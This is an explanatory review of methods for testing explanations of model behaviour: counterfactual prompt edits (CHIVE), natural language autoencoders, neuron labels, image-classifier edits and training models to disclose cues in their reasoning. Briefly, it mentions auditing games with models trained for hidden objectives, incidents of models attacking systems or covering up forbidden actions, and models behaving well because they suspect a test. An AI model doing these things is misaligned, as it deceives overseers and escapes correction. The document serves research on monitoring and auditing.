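The simulator could read activations but not change them. Changing the prompt would have meant running the experiment, and changing the activations would have come close to that. The simulator therefore could not make the stronger use of NLAs that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) demonstrate with a rhyming couplet in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The NLA's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference between them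 to the model's own activations. The model changed its rhyme about half the time, which is evidence the description alone could not provide that the plan influenced the output.

#### What the tools leave out

Sometimes the tools did help. In the randomNum case, the NLA described Gemma as probably generating a random integer between min and max, which Karvonen and colleagues report helped the simulator predict that the names were the cause. In another case, Gemma described a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, but it was a by-product of converting a program back into source code. The simulator predicted that this mistake would depend on the surrounding code, but the NLA's descriptions repeated the phrase about optimisation and never mentioned that code, which correctly suggested that Gemma had memorised the association.

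Other readings misled the simulator. When a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video streaming site, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions often mentioned famous streamers, so the simulator concluded that the default didn't matter. Without the NLA, the simulator had leaned towards the right answer because it noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

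The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues had Opus 4.8 check the NLA outputs for 479 true claims and then reviewed the statements it flagged. Only 3 claims (0.6%) had an output explicitly stating that the feature caused the behaviour. Checking the description of every token raised this to only 1.2%, so which tokens the simulator checked doesn't explain the low figure.

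Weaker clues were common, but added almost nothing to what the simulator could infer from the conversation. A judge model that wasn't told which claims were true found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. On their own, these clues gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 from the conversation alone on the same claims. Combining the two raised the AUROC by 0.001.

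The simulator may also have given too much weight to a tool reporting nothing relevant. When a tool's output changed the simulator's answer, the new answer was usually that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. A general shift towards "no effect" would not lower the AUROC, which depends only on how the simulator ranks the claims. The flat AUROC scores therefore mean that the tools also failed to help the simulator separate true claims from false ones.

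A reader of the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, suggests that many of these behaviours may reflect patterns in the training data and involve little processing that a tool could detect. For example, if most lists of television shows begin with the best one, a model could learn to favour the first item without representing a reason for it. This explanation is plausible for some cases, but nobody has tested it on CHIVE's data.

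### Why hidden quirks are easier to find

The researchers chose these three tools because they had helped in *auditing games*. In a typical game, one team trains a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret objective, and an investigator tries to discover it. In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents with an NLA were better than agents without one at finding the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour. Those with an NLA could succeed even without access to the data that had caused the misalignment.

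A quirk from narrow training often shows up inside the model as a concept that the conversation doesn't account for. Karvonen and colleagues describe a successful way to find a word that a model has learned to keep secret. The investigator reads the activations just as the model begins its reply and looks for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. The same strategy would find nothing unusual in the randomNum case, because the words "max" and "min" are in the prompt. The prompt contains the cause along with many other features, and the investigator has to work out which one matters.

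Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that reading individual neurons helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a specific purpose. Their method compares each neuron with the same neuron before that training. An auditor can't make this comparison for a mistake like Gemma's, because no earlier version of the model is known to lack the mistake. Good results in auditing games are therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain everyday behaviour.

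### Suggesting hypotheses and choosing between them

In the CHIVE test, the simulator receives a hypothesis and only has to judge whether it is right, so a tool that does badly at this could still be useful for suggesting hypotheses that nobody had considered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs for this purpose. They acknowledge that the NLAs' descriptions can contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions, so they look for recurring themes in the descriptions and check their conclusions by other means.

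In one of their cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with replies still in the original language. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in one of the prompts, the model still answered in Russian. The researchers got the hypothesis from the NLA, but they needed the training data and the prompt edit to check it.

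Karvonen and colleagues tested whether anyone needs the tool for this. They described the behaviour in each of four published NLA cases without mentioning the cause, and asked two language models for their five best guesses, ten times each. Both models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, had finished training before the NLA work came out. A judge looked for the first guess that matched the published cause:

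| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: in first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: in first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Prompts translated in the training data, replies left untranslated | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Gives the right answer although its calculator returned a wrong one | The model had worked out the answer itself | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
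| Completes a rhyming couplet | The model had planned the last word in advance | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Keeps giving a wrong answer after reasoning its way to the right one | The model had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case, and usually far more often. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to find approximately the right cause of an unexpected behaviour. If so, investigators need more help choosing between hypotheses than coming up with them.

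The check weakens the case for NLAs as a source of new ideas, but four examples are too few to settle the matter. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced what they included. Anthropic had also reported the planning of rhymes in an older Claude model, so the guessers' training data may have included that finding. Some guesses also take much more work to check than others. CHIVE can test ten prompt edits for about a dollar, whereas searching a company's training data for ten different faults could take people weeks. When checking is that slow, a tool that ranks the right guess first instead of third would be useful.

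CHIVE can't show how often an investigator fails to think of the right cause. Failed investigations tend to drop out when the judge gives them low scores, so the dataset mostly contains cases where the investigator found a convincing explanation. The researchers agree that tools can help generate hypotheses in other kinds of work, such as scanning many conversations for unusual readings or looking for a fine-tuned model's quirk.

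### Anthropic's change of priorities

The result matters because AI companies are using these tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind.

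One reason for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra can do much more without written reasoning than their predecessors could. Another is the growing need to investigate incidents where models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted or which contextual factors drove its decisions, and calls both natural questions for interpretability.

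CHIVE's results are most relevant to the question about contextual factors. For everyday behaviours, activation-reading tools did not help simulators identify those factors, while editing the prompt and rerunning the model identified many of them with few resources. Investigators who suspect that one line of a model's instructions led to an incident should therefore try removing that line, if they can recreate the situation safely.

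Explanations of what the model was thinking are harder to test this way. In a commentary on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of CHIVE's developers argues that tools are most likely to help where prompt edits can't. For example, a model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. Checking this would require a fake scenario that looks completely real but still gives the model a chance to cause serious harm, which is very hard to build. The developer considers the CHIVE evaluation a fair test and its result a reason to think less of the tools, but says it did not test their best use.

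Claims about a model's thoughts often imply claims about what caused its behaviour. If a company reports that its model regarded bypassing a permission check as legitimate, readers will tend to infer that the model would otherwise have respected the check. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating such causal claims as suggestive evidence until tools do better on tests like theirs. They also point out that most case studies in companies' system cards don't show what a reader could have learned from the conversation alone. Adding that comparison would take little effort and would show how much of each conclusion came from the tool.

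## Testing explanations of neurons and image classifiers

An investigator who reads a model's activations through a sparse autoencoder relies on the short labels given to its features, and a wrong label will mislead even a careful investigator. Testers can check these labels, and those of single neurons, by generating inputs and measuring the activations. With image generators, they can also test explanations of image classifiers, such as the claim that a skin cancer app reacts to the colour of the surrounding skin.

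### What a label predicts

A neuron produces a number, its activation, for each image or each token of text. Researchers looked for neurons with recognisable functions long before language models could write labels for them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early work on image models, which found that the first layers detect edges and deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. Later work on text models found neurons that track quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A *feature* is a pattern of activity across many neurons, which researchers hope will match a single concept more closely than a neuron does.

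If a neuron is correctly labelled "dog breeds", it should activate on text about poodles and beagles and not on other text. To check the first prediction, a tester can have a language model write sentences that mention various breeds. Random sentences are a weak test of the second, because a sentence about taxes probably won't activate the neuron even if it responds to all animals. Near misses, such as sentences about wolves, cats and dog food, are much more informative. The tester can also work backwards, by finding text that activates the neuron and checking whether it mentions a breed.

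In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used a simpler test for their labels of GPT-2's neurons. GPT-4 read passages of text along with a neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short label for the neuron (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, using the label to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

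About 1,700 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of labels scored poorly. OpenAI raised the scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples to a label, measuring the neuron's activations on them and having GPT-4 revise the label. More capable models also wrote better labels, but GPT-4's were still worse than those written by people.

### False positives and false negatives

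In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8 much more strictly. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers put each one in a sentence. If the neuron didn't activate, the label's prediction was a false positive. To find false negatives, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label. In a manual check, they found that over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

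Many labels failed in both directions:

| Label | Activates the neuron, as predicted | Fits the label but doesn't activate the neuron | Activates the neuron but doesn't fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | A music class every Wednesday | Thursday as the day for grocery shopping | Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| Colour-related words | A sky in violet and pink | A garden in shades of magenta | A woman opening her own bakery |
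| Reflexive pronouns | "They blamed themselves" | "She prepared herself" | Someone twisting a doorknob |

The researchers summarised the errors with two measures:

precision = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) ÷ (inputs that fit the label)

recall = (inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron) ÷ (inputs that activate the neuron)

Average precision was 0.64, meaning that about a third of the inputs that should have activated the neuron didn't. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the inputs that did activate it were outside the label. The labels were among the best 0.6% by GPT-4's own score. Within this group, higher scores didn't go with better results (the correlation was −0.1).

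Huang and colleagues show how a bad label can get a perfect score from GPT-4. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron activates only on "2000". The score was based on ten passages, five with very high activations and five picked at random. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages contains it, so the test will almost always miss the error. A tester who generates inputs from the label will use "2001" about half the time and see the problem immediately.

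The strict test may hold the labels to a standard they were never meant to meet, because it counts any activation above zero, while a high GPT-4 score means only that a label accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations. This may excuse some of the false negatives, since a neuron could respond strongly to days of the week and weakly to many other things, but it doesn't excuse the false positives, because a neuron for days of the week should respond to Thursday.

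The labels can also be ambiguous. For example, the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", so a tester often has to decide what a label means before testing it. Huang and colleagues left out ambiguous sentences and suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

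Researchers studying features have encountered similar problems. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* finds that automatically written labels tend to be too broad, and tests them on sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do. If a feature responds only to dog breeds, for example, sentences about cats will show that the label "animals" is too broad. The labels improved when they consisted of separate components, which allows for features with more than one meaning, and when the explainer refined them step by step.

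Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, label features without using passages of text. They insert a feature's direction, the list of numbers that defines it, into a language model's own activations, and train the model's later layers to describe it in words. The trained model can describe features it wasn't trained on, including features from separately trained sparse autoencoders. Labelling a feature this way doesn't require collecting its activations, but the labels still need to be tested, and a tester would have to collect activations for that.

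### Whether the model uses the neuron

A neuron can respond reliably to a concept without affecting what the model does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The label "full stops" would be accurate in both cases.

Huang and colleagues therefore changed the activations themselves. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the values they have when the model reads "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, with tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. They measured how often the model gave the answer that matched the swapped values.

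For most tasks, picking neurons by the scores of their labels worked no better than picking them at random. Numbers were the only exception, and even there the labels did far worse than simply picking the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words. So the model did have neurons that affected its use of these concepts, but GPT-4's labels were a poor guide to them, and for most tasks would not help an engineer decide which part of the model to edit.

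No single neuron changed the model's answers in any of the tasks. Even the small subsets that had a clear effect contained hundreds of neurons. A label for a single neuron may therefore be the wrong kind of explanation, even when it is accurate.

### Drawing pictures from a label

Labels for neurons in image models are harder to test with existing data, because nobody has a collection of photographs for every possible label. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, have an image generator draw them:

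1. Give the label to the generator as a prompt and collect the images, for example 50 of them.
2. Run the image model on these and on a control set of ordinary photographs, and record the neuron's activations.
3. Measure how much more strongly the neuron responds to the generated images.

They use two scores for the last step. One is the AUC (the measure that the CHIVE study called AUROC), which here is the share of pairs, each with one generated image and one control image, in which the generated image activates the neuron more. The other is the mean activation difference:

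MAD = (mean activation on generated images − mean activation on control images) ÷ (standard deviation on control images)

A neuron in an image model's output layer has a known meaning, such as "coffee mug", so Kopf and colleagues could use these neurons to check their method. Across four models, correct labels averaged an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and random labels averaged 0.44 to 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The neurons responded slightly more to generated images than to real photographs of the same thing.

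For neurons deeper inside six models, the scores depended heavily on the labelling method. INVERT, which picks the best match from the names of the categories in a dataset, had average AUCs of 0.73 to 0.96. CLIP-Dissect, which picks from a list that includes 20,000 common English words, had 0.78 to 0.95. MILAN, which writes free descriptions, had only 0.44 to 0.65. But MILAN tends to write labels that are hard for the generator to draw, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", so its low scores reflect the generator's limits as well as the quality of the labels. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by their AUC on real images. Scores were generally lower for neurons in earlier layers, which respond to things that are hard to describe in words, such as textures.

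CoSy checks whether images that fit a label activate the neuron, but it doesn't search for other things that activate it. If a neuron responds to all dogs, the label "poodle" could get a perfect AUC. To catch this, testers need to run the model on a broad set of images and have someone judge which ones fit the label. A supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) gives a cost of about $2.20 per label, with three crowd workers per image and 180 images per neuron, and the expected error in the resulting correlation is still 20% to 25%.

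#### Searching for a better label

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images to improve labels as well as test them. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is given a list of concepts and how strongly each activates the neuron, and proposes a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of the new concept, which is then added to the list with the neuron's average activation on those pictures. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept that covers the best ones so far. For one neuron, the initial candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final label was "weightlifting".

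LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95 on CoSy, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. For about a quarter of the neurons, the winning label came from the language model and was not in the starting vocabulary. However, LINE and CoSy used the same image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, so LINE could have found prompts that suit this generator's style. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used a different generator in LINE, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

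They also measured the correlation between a neuron's activations on real photographs and how well each photograph matches the label, as judged by another model. This measure uses no generated images. LINE again came first overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05, compared with 0.04 for the next best method and 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. Zaigrajew and colleagues take LINE's ranking as evidence that its labels describe the full range of a neuron's activity. I doubt this, given such a low correlation. Errors by the judging model may explain some of the weakness, but a label can get a nearly perfect AUC and still account for very little of what a neuron does on ordinary photographs.

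### Changing one thing in a photograph

For a claim about what an image classifier relies on, the tester needs an edited photograph instead of a new one. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, in *LANCE* (2023), make the edit in words first, because changing one word in a sentence is easier than changing one thing in a picture. The steps are as follows:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph, for example as husky dogs pulling a dog sled across a snowy field.
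2. A language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of image (such as photo or painting). A filter removes edits that are too close in meaning to the correct answer.
3. An image generator redraws the photograph to match the new caption, while keeping the rest as close to the original as it can.
4. The classifier labels both versions.

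ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, gave "dogsled" a probability of 53% on the original photograph. When the generator turned the huskies into schnauzers, with the sled still in the picture, the top prediction became "standard schnauzer", at 80%, and "dogsled" dropped out of the top five. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that the training data may have included few pictures of schnauzers pulling sleds.

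The new answer is defensible, because the picture does show schnauzers and the classifier has to divide its probability between dog categories and a sled category. But the original picture was ambiguous in the same way, since huskies also have their own category, and the classifier gave the sled category a higher probability. So the breed affects whether the classifier answers "dogsled", which a tester would not have learned from its correct answer to the original.

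The researchers grouped similar edits and looked for groups with large effects. Moving a passenger from a car to a bus changed ResNet-50's confidence in "seat belt" by 31 percentage points on average, although the type of vehicle was barely visible. Recolouring the surroundings changed the model's confidence in "howler monkey" by 40 points. Across 15 categories known to be difficult, four classifiers were 4 to 8 points less accurate on the edited images than on the originals.

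Some of that drop may come from the edits rather than from classifier errors. Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edited images and thought the original answer was still plausible for 95% of them. If the other 5% no longer showed the right object, they could account for most of the smallest drop and a good part of the largest. The individual cases are better evidence than the averages, because a person can look at the picture and see whether the sled is still there.

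### Having physicians read the images

A layperson can tell a husky from a schnauzer but may not be able to describe what changed between two pictures of a mole, so DeGrave, Cai and colleagues had dermatologists interpret the generated images in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). They studied five AI systems that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two were smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and one imitated the winner of a public competition.

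The usual tool for explaining image classifiers is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. It is of limited use here because it can't separate a mole's colour, pattern and texture, which all occupy the same place. The researchers instead trained ten generators, one for each system on each of two image collections, to redraw a photograph so that the system would change its answer. The generator made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of every original.

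The researchers discarded any pair whose images fell on the same side of the system's decision threshold, or in which dermatologists saw visual artefacts. Two dermatologists then independently examined the remaining pairs in random order, without information that might have biased them. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and how the images differed. The analysis covered thousands of generated images.

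Some of the differences were signs that dermatologists also use, such as darker pigment, several colours in one lesion and irregular pigment networks. Others were in the skin around the lesion, including pinker skin, brown spots and hair. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that the systems rely partly on medically sensible signs and partly on potentially undesirable ones, such as the texture of the background skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Relying on the second kind could be dangerous in an app, because colour balance depends on the phone and the lighting.

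Several parts of the design guard against the generator misleading the dermatologists. An earlier version of the technique sometimes changed things that had no effect on the system's output, so the researchers altered the training to discourage this. They also compared the two generated images with each other instead of with the original, so if the generator blurs every image slightly, the dermatologists won't record blur as a difference. They trained all the generators with the same settings, so a difference that appears for one system but not another is less likely to be an artifact of the generator.

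These precautions don't fully separate attributes that change together. If the "malignant" version has both a darker lesion and more brown spots on the surrounding skin, the system may have responded mainly to the lesion. A tester can check the effect of a simple attribute without a generator, for example by using a program to make a real photograph slightly pinker and running the system again.

### Agents that design their own experiments

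LANCE and the dermatology study follow a fixed procedure. An investigator agent can instead decide what to try next after each result, as CHIVE's investigator does with prompts. MAIA (2024) does this for image models. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a compact version of MAIA's instructions, in which the agent can retrieve the real images that most activate a neuron, generate new images from text, edit existing ones and read the neuron's activation on any image. The agent writes short programs that combine these tools, looks at the results and updates its hypothesis. When it is confident, it gives a description and a short label.

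Suppose the images that most activate a neuron all show dogs in the snow. The agent could generate images of dogs on a beach and of snowy fields without dogs, and find that the neuron responds only to the dogs. It could then edit the dogs into wolves to see whether the neuron responds to them too. A method that only describes the top images would probably have included the snow in the label.

The agent is instructed to prefer small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and in *AnyBottle* it has to conclude after 25 rounds. Small experiments save computation, but a single generated image can activate a neuron by accident. LINE generates five images per concept, with different camera angles and lighting, so its results are slightly more stable. Zaigrajew and colleagues also argue that LINE's fixed loop is easier to follow and control than an agent that can use its tools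 freely.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA to find out which attributes a whole classifier relies on, such as the background behind an object. The agent, SAIA, can reuse the results of earlier experiments in later ones and can ask for a summary of what a set of images has in common. Its main addition is a final check, in which it tests its conclusion on new cases and goes back to experimenting if the conclusion doesn't match the classifier's behaviour.

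The researchers tested SAIA on classifiers built to have 18 known types of reliance, so they could check whether its conclusions were right. An ordinary classifier's reliances aren't known in advance, and they may be weaker and less clear-cut than those built in deliberately.

### When the generator changes too much

Image generators, like text generators, can change more than the tester intended. In LANCE, changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also changed the person's apparent gender and made them muscular, and changing "people" to "athletes" changed their apparent race. The generator learned these associations from its training data. A classifier trained on similar pictures may well have learned them too, which would make it especially likely to react to the unintended changes.

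The generator may also leave artefacts, which can be harder to spot. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou et al., 2025) gives the example of a generator that adds a blob resembling a bus. If the classifier changes its answer, it may have recognised a bus or reacted to the unusual pixels.

Their own experiment shows how artefacts build up. They took street scenes that a classifier had labelled "stop" and edited one object at a time until the answer became "move". In one scene, a car blocks the road. People agreed that the answer should change once the car was gone, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer did. DenseNet, an older type of image classifier, needed six edits. By then the generator had also removed a pavement and a building and added a strange halo, so this is not good evidence that DenseNet relies on buildings.

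In the sample that volunteers inspected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answer after an average of 2.2 edits, and the volunteers judged 81% of the final images free of noticeable faults. EfficientNet, another older type of classifier, needed an average of 6.0 edits, and only 30% of its final images were judged free of noticeable faults. Spanos and colleagues argue that the older classifiers don't use the concepts that people use. That may be true, but the more edits a classifier needs, the harder it is to tell what finally changed its answer.

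The simplest control is to run the photograph through the generator without changing the caption. Prabhu and colleagues did this for their whole test set, and all four classifiers scored within half a point of their accuracy on the originals. This rules out redrawing as the cause of the drop, but the edit could still be responsible, since painting a new dog over an old one may leave traces that redrawing the same dog does not.

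Their baseline with random edits comes closer to testing this. Replacing a random word in the caption lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.0 point, compared with 5.8 for the targeted edits. For CLIP, though, random edits lowered accuracy by 6.1 points and targeted edits by 8.0, so much of its drop may come from editing in general. A stricter control for the sled picture would replace the huskies with different huskies. If the classifier still predicts "dogsled" after that edit but not after the change to schnauzers, the breed is a much more convincing explanation.

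Removing an object has the same problem. Zaigrajew and colleagues checked some of LINE's labels by erasing the named object from real photographs. When the generator removed a volcano or a steam train, the activation of the matching neuron fell almost to zero. In other cases, the generator failed to erase the object or damaged the rest of the image, and the researchers could not tell whether the label or the edit was at fault. Erasing a different object of similar size from the same photograph would help, because a drop in activation after that edit would suggest that damage to the image was the cause.

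## Training models to predict and explain their own behaviour

When researchers edit an input and rerun the target model, they can use the model's behaviour before and after the edit as training data. If an explanation led a simulator to the wrong prediction, they can train the model to write a better explanation. They can also skip the explanation and train the model to predict whether an edit would change its answer.

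### Training on a simulator's mistakes

Hase and Potts call their method Counterfactual Simulation Training. It runs for up to six rounds, with these steps:

1. Make pairs of inputs. In the main experiments, one input is a question with a planted cue and the other is the same question without it.
2. Run the target model on both, and keep the chain of thought it writes for the question with the cue.
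3. Give a simulator that question, the chain of thought and the answer, and have it predict the target model's answer without the cue. The chain of thought counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. Have the target model rewrite each unfaithful chain of thought to state the cue's influence openly. Allow up to ten attempts to produce one that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
5. Train the target model on the results, and start again.

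Training minimises a loss with two parts. The first makes the faithful chains of thought and their answers more probable, and the second, with 0.4 times the weight, makes the unfaithful ones less probable. An example's weight also depends on whether its chain of thought helped or misled the simulator, compared with a simulator that saw only the answer.

The method doesn't discourage models from following cues, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, as long as they disclose this in their reasoning. In one example, a woman who ate a donut her husband was saving asks whether she did wrong, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's view but justified its "no" by calling the act minor. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes", but that it would adjust its response to align with the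 user's perspective.

The new text isn't necessarily a better description of how the old model reached "no". Training may have changed the reasoning itself, so that the model now works out its own view first and then follows the cue. Either way, a monitor would benefit, because the text now shows what the model would have answered without the cue.

#### Measuring the gain

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most cues don't change the answer. If cues change 16% of the answers, a monitor that never reports any influence is right 84% of the time. Hase and Potts therefore use the *G-mean*, which is the square root of the measure in OpenAI's system card:

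G-mean = √( recall × (1 − false alarm rate) )

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the monitor detects, and the false alarm rate is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. With 25% recall and 2% false alarms, the G-mean is √(0.25 × 0.98) ≈ 0.49. The same monitor would be about 86% accurate in the example above, even though it misses three quarters of the influenced answers.

Hase and Potts report a headline gain of 35 points on cues. Across four datasets, gpt-oss-120b's G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. A monitor that saw only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the chains of thought. Prompting was much less effective. Even with a prompt that described the whole test, Qwen3-235B scored about 25 points below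 the trained version, and telling gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer made little difference.

Rewriting was also much faster than plain reinforcement learning, which samples several chains of thought and rewards the faithful ones. Rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. Rewriting also did better on kinds of cue that the model had not seen in training (81% against 67%). This is probably because reinforcement learning has few good examples to reward when a model's chains of thought rarely mention that it followed a cue. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while the average after rewriting was 133.

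#### Where the gains stop

The gains were much smaller on general counterfactuals, the related questions that a language model writes without planting a cue. Simulators' accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the chains of thought became more informative, and their benefit to the simulator grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and to 3.0 on the other. On the remaining two, accuracy rose only because the target model's answers became easier to predict. A fifth dataset, of exam questions that mainly test knowledge, showed no improvement.

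Training on cues didn't transfer to general counterfactuals either. This suggests that the model mostly learned to check whether someone had suggested an answer and to say so if the suggestion affected its own. That habit is useful to a monitor looking for deference to users, but it won't explain why a model misjudged a question about minerals.

Even within the cue setting, the method worked less well on hints against an answer, such as the comment "# INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM" beside one of the options. These hints changed Qwen3-235B's answers nearly as often as ordinary ones (18% versus 22% of the time). But the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts point out that the hints rely on negation, which language models have handled badly in the past. An auditor who tested the trained model only with hints in favour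 of an answer would overestimate how open its reasoning is.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Models that haven't been trained to predict their own behaviour are often wrong about how an edit to their prompt would affect them. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) inserted a short misleading fact into a school maths problem. The insertion changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, yet both models predicted that their answers would stay the same. They also told Claude Opus 4.7 to introduce helper variables called "for_", "while_" and "range_" in a piece of code. Opus predicted that it would still not use a loop, but it used one in all five attempts.

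The researchers then generated training questions from about 100 datasets and used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions. This improved the overall scores of models from three families, and some of the improvement transferred to tasks outside the training data. To keep models from scoring well by always answering "no change", the researchers measured improvement over a rule based only on how often the model's answers change.

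Karvonen and colleagues trained models in a similar way on CHIVE data, which come from an agent's experiments on odd behaviours in ordinary conversations. The model sees one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, and answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether the edit would change a specified behaviour. Qwen3-8B learned from about 37,000 such questions, based on investigations by Claude Opus. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B learned from about 40,000, based on its investigations of itself. Training Qwen3.5-397B this way is a useful control, since Qwen3-8B might simply have absorbed some of Opus's knowledge.

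Neither model trained on questions about planted hints, so Karvonen and colleagues used these as a test. Some hints were a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and others were suggested answers to exam questions. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversations and answered the same question about the Qwen models. The table gives the share of answers changed by a hint that each model recognised as such, and the share of unaffected answers that it wrongly attributed to the hint:

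| Model making the prediction | User's opinion: recognised | User's opinion: false alarms | Exam hints: recognised | Exam hints: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
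| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the small model's answers were almost all "yes" and the large model's were almost all "no". Training helped both models tell the cases apart, though the large model still gave too few "yes" answers. Earlier training on hints had transferred only narrowly, for example from one wording of a hint to another, so it is impressive that training on ordinary conversations transferred to hints at all.

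The trained models also improved on CHIVE questions from new investigations, including conversations generated by an automated testing tool that wasn't used to produce the training data. But their AUROC was within 0.03 of Opus's on every set. Opus had no special training and was given only the conversation, so anyone with access to Opus gains little from training a small model to predict its own behaviour. The result for Qwen3.5-397B is more relevant to developers of the strongest models, who have no stronger model to use instead.

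When Karvonen and colleagues added back the claims they had filtered out, the trained models did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 for the small model and 0.033 for the large one. Most of the advantage came from behaviours without a clear cause. The models may have learned habits that are visible across thousands of examples but not in a single conversation.

#### Training on whole explanations

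A yes-or-no prediction is useful only if somebody has already thought of the right edit. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to answer "why did you do that?" with a report that lists the causes of the behaviour and the experiments that support each one.

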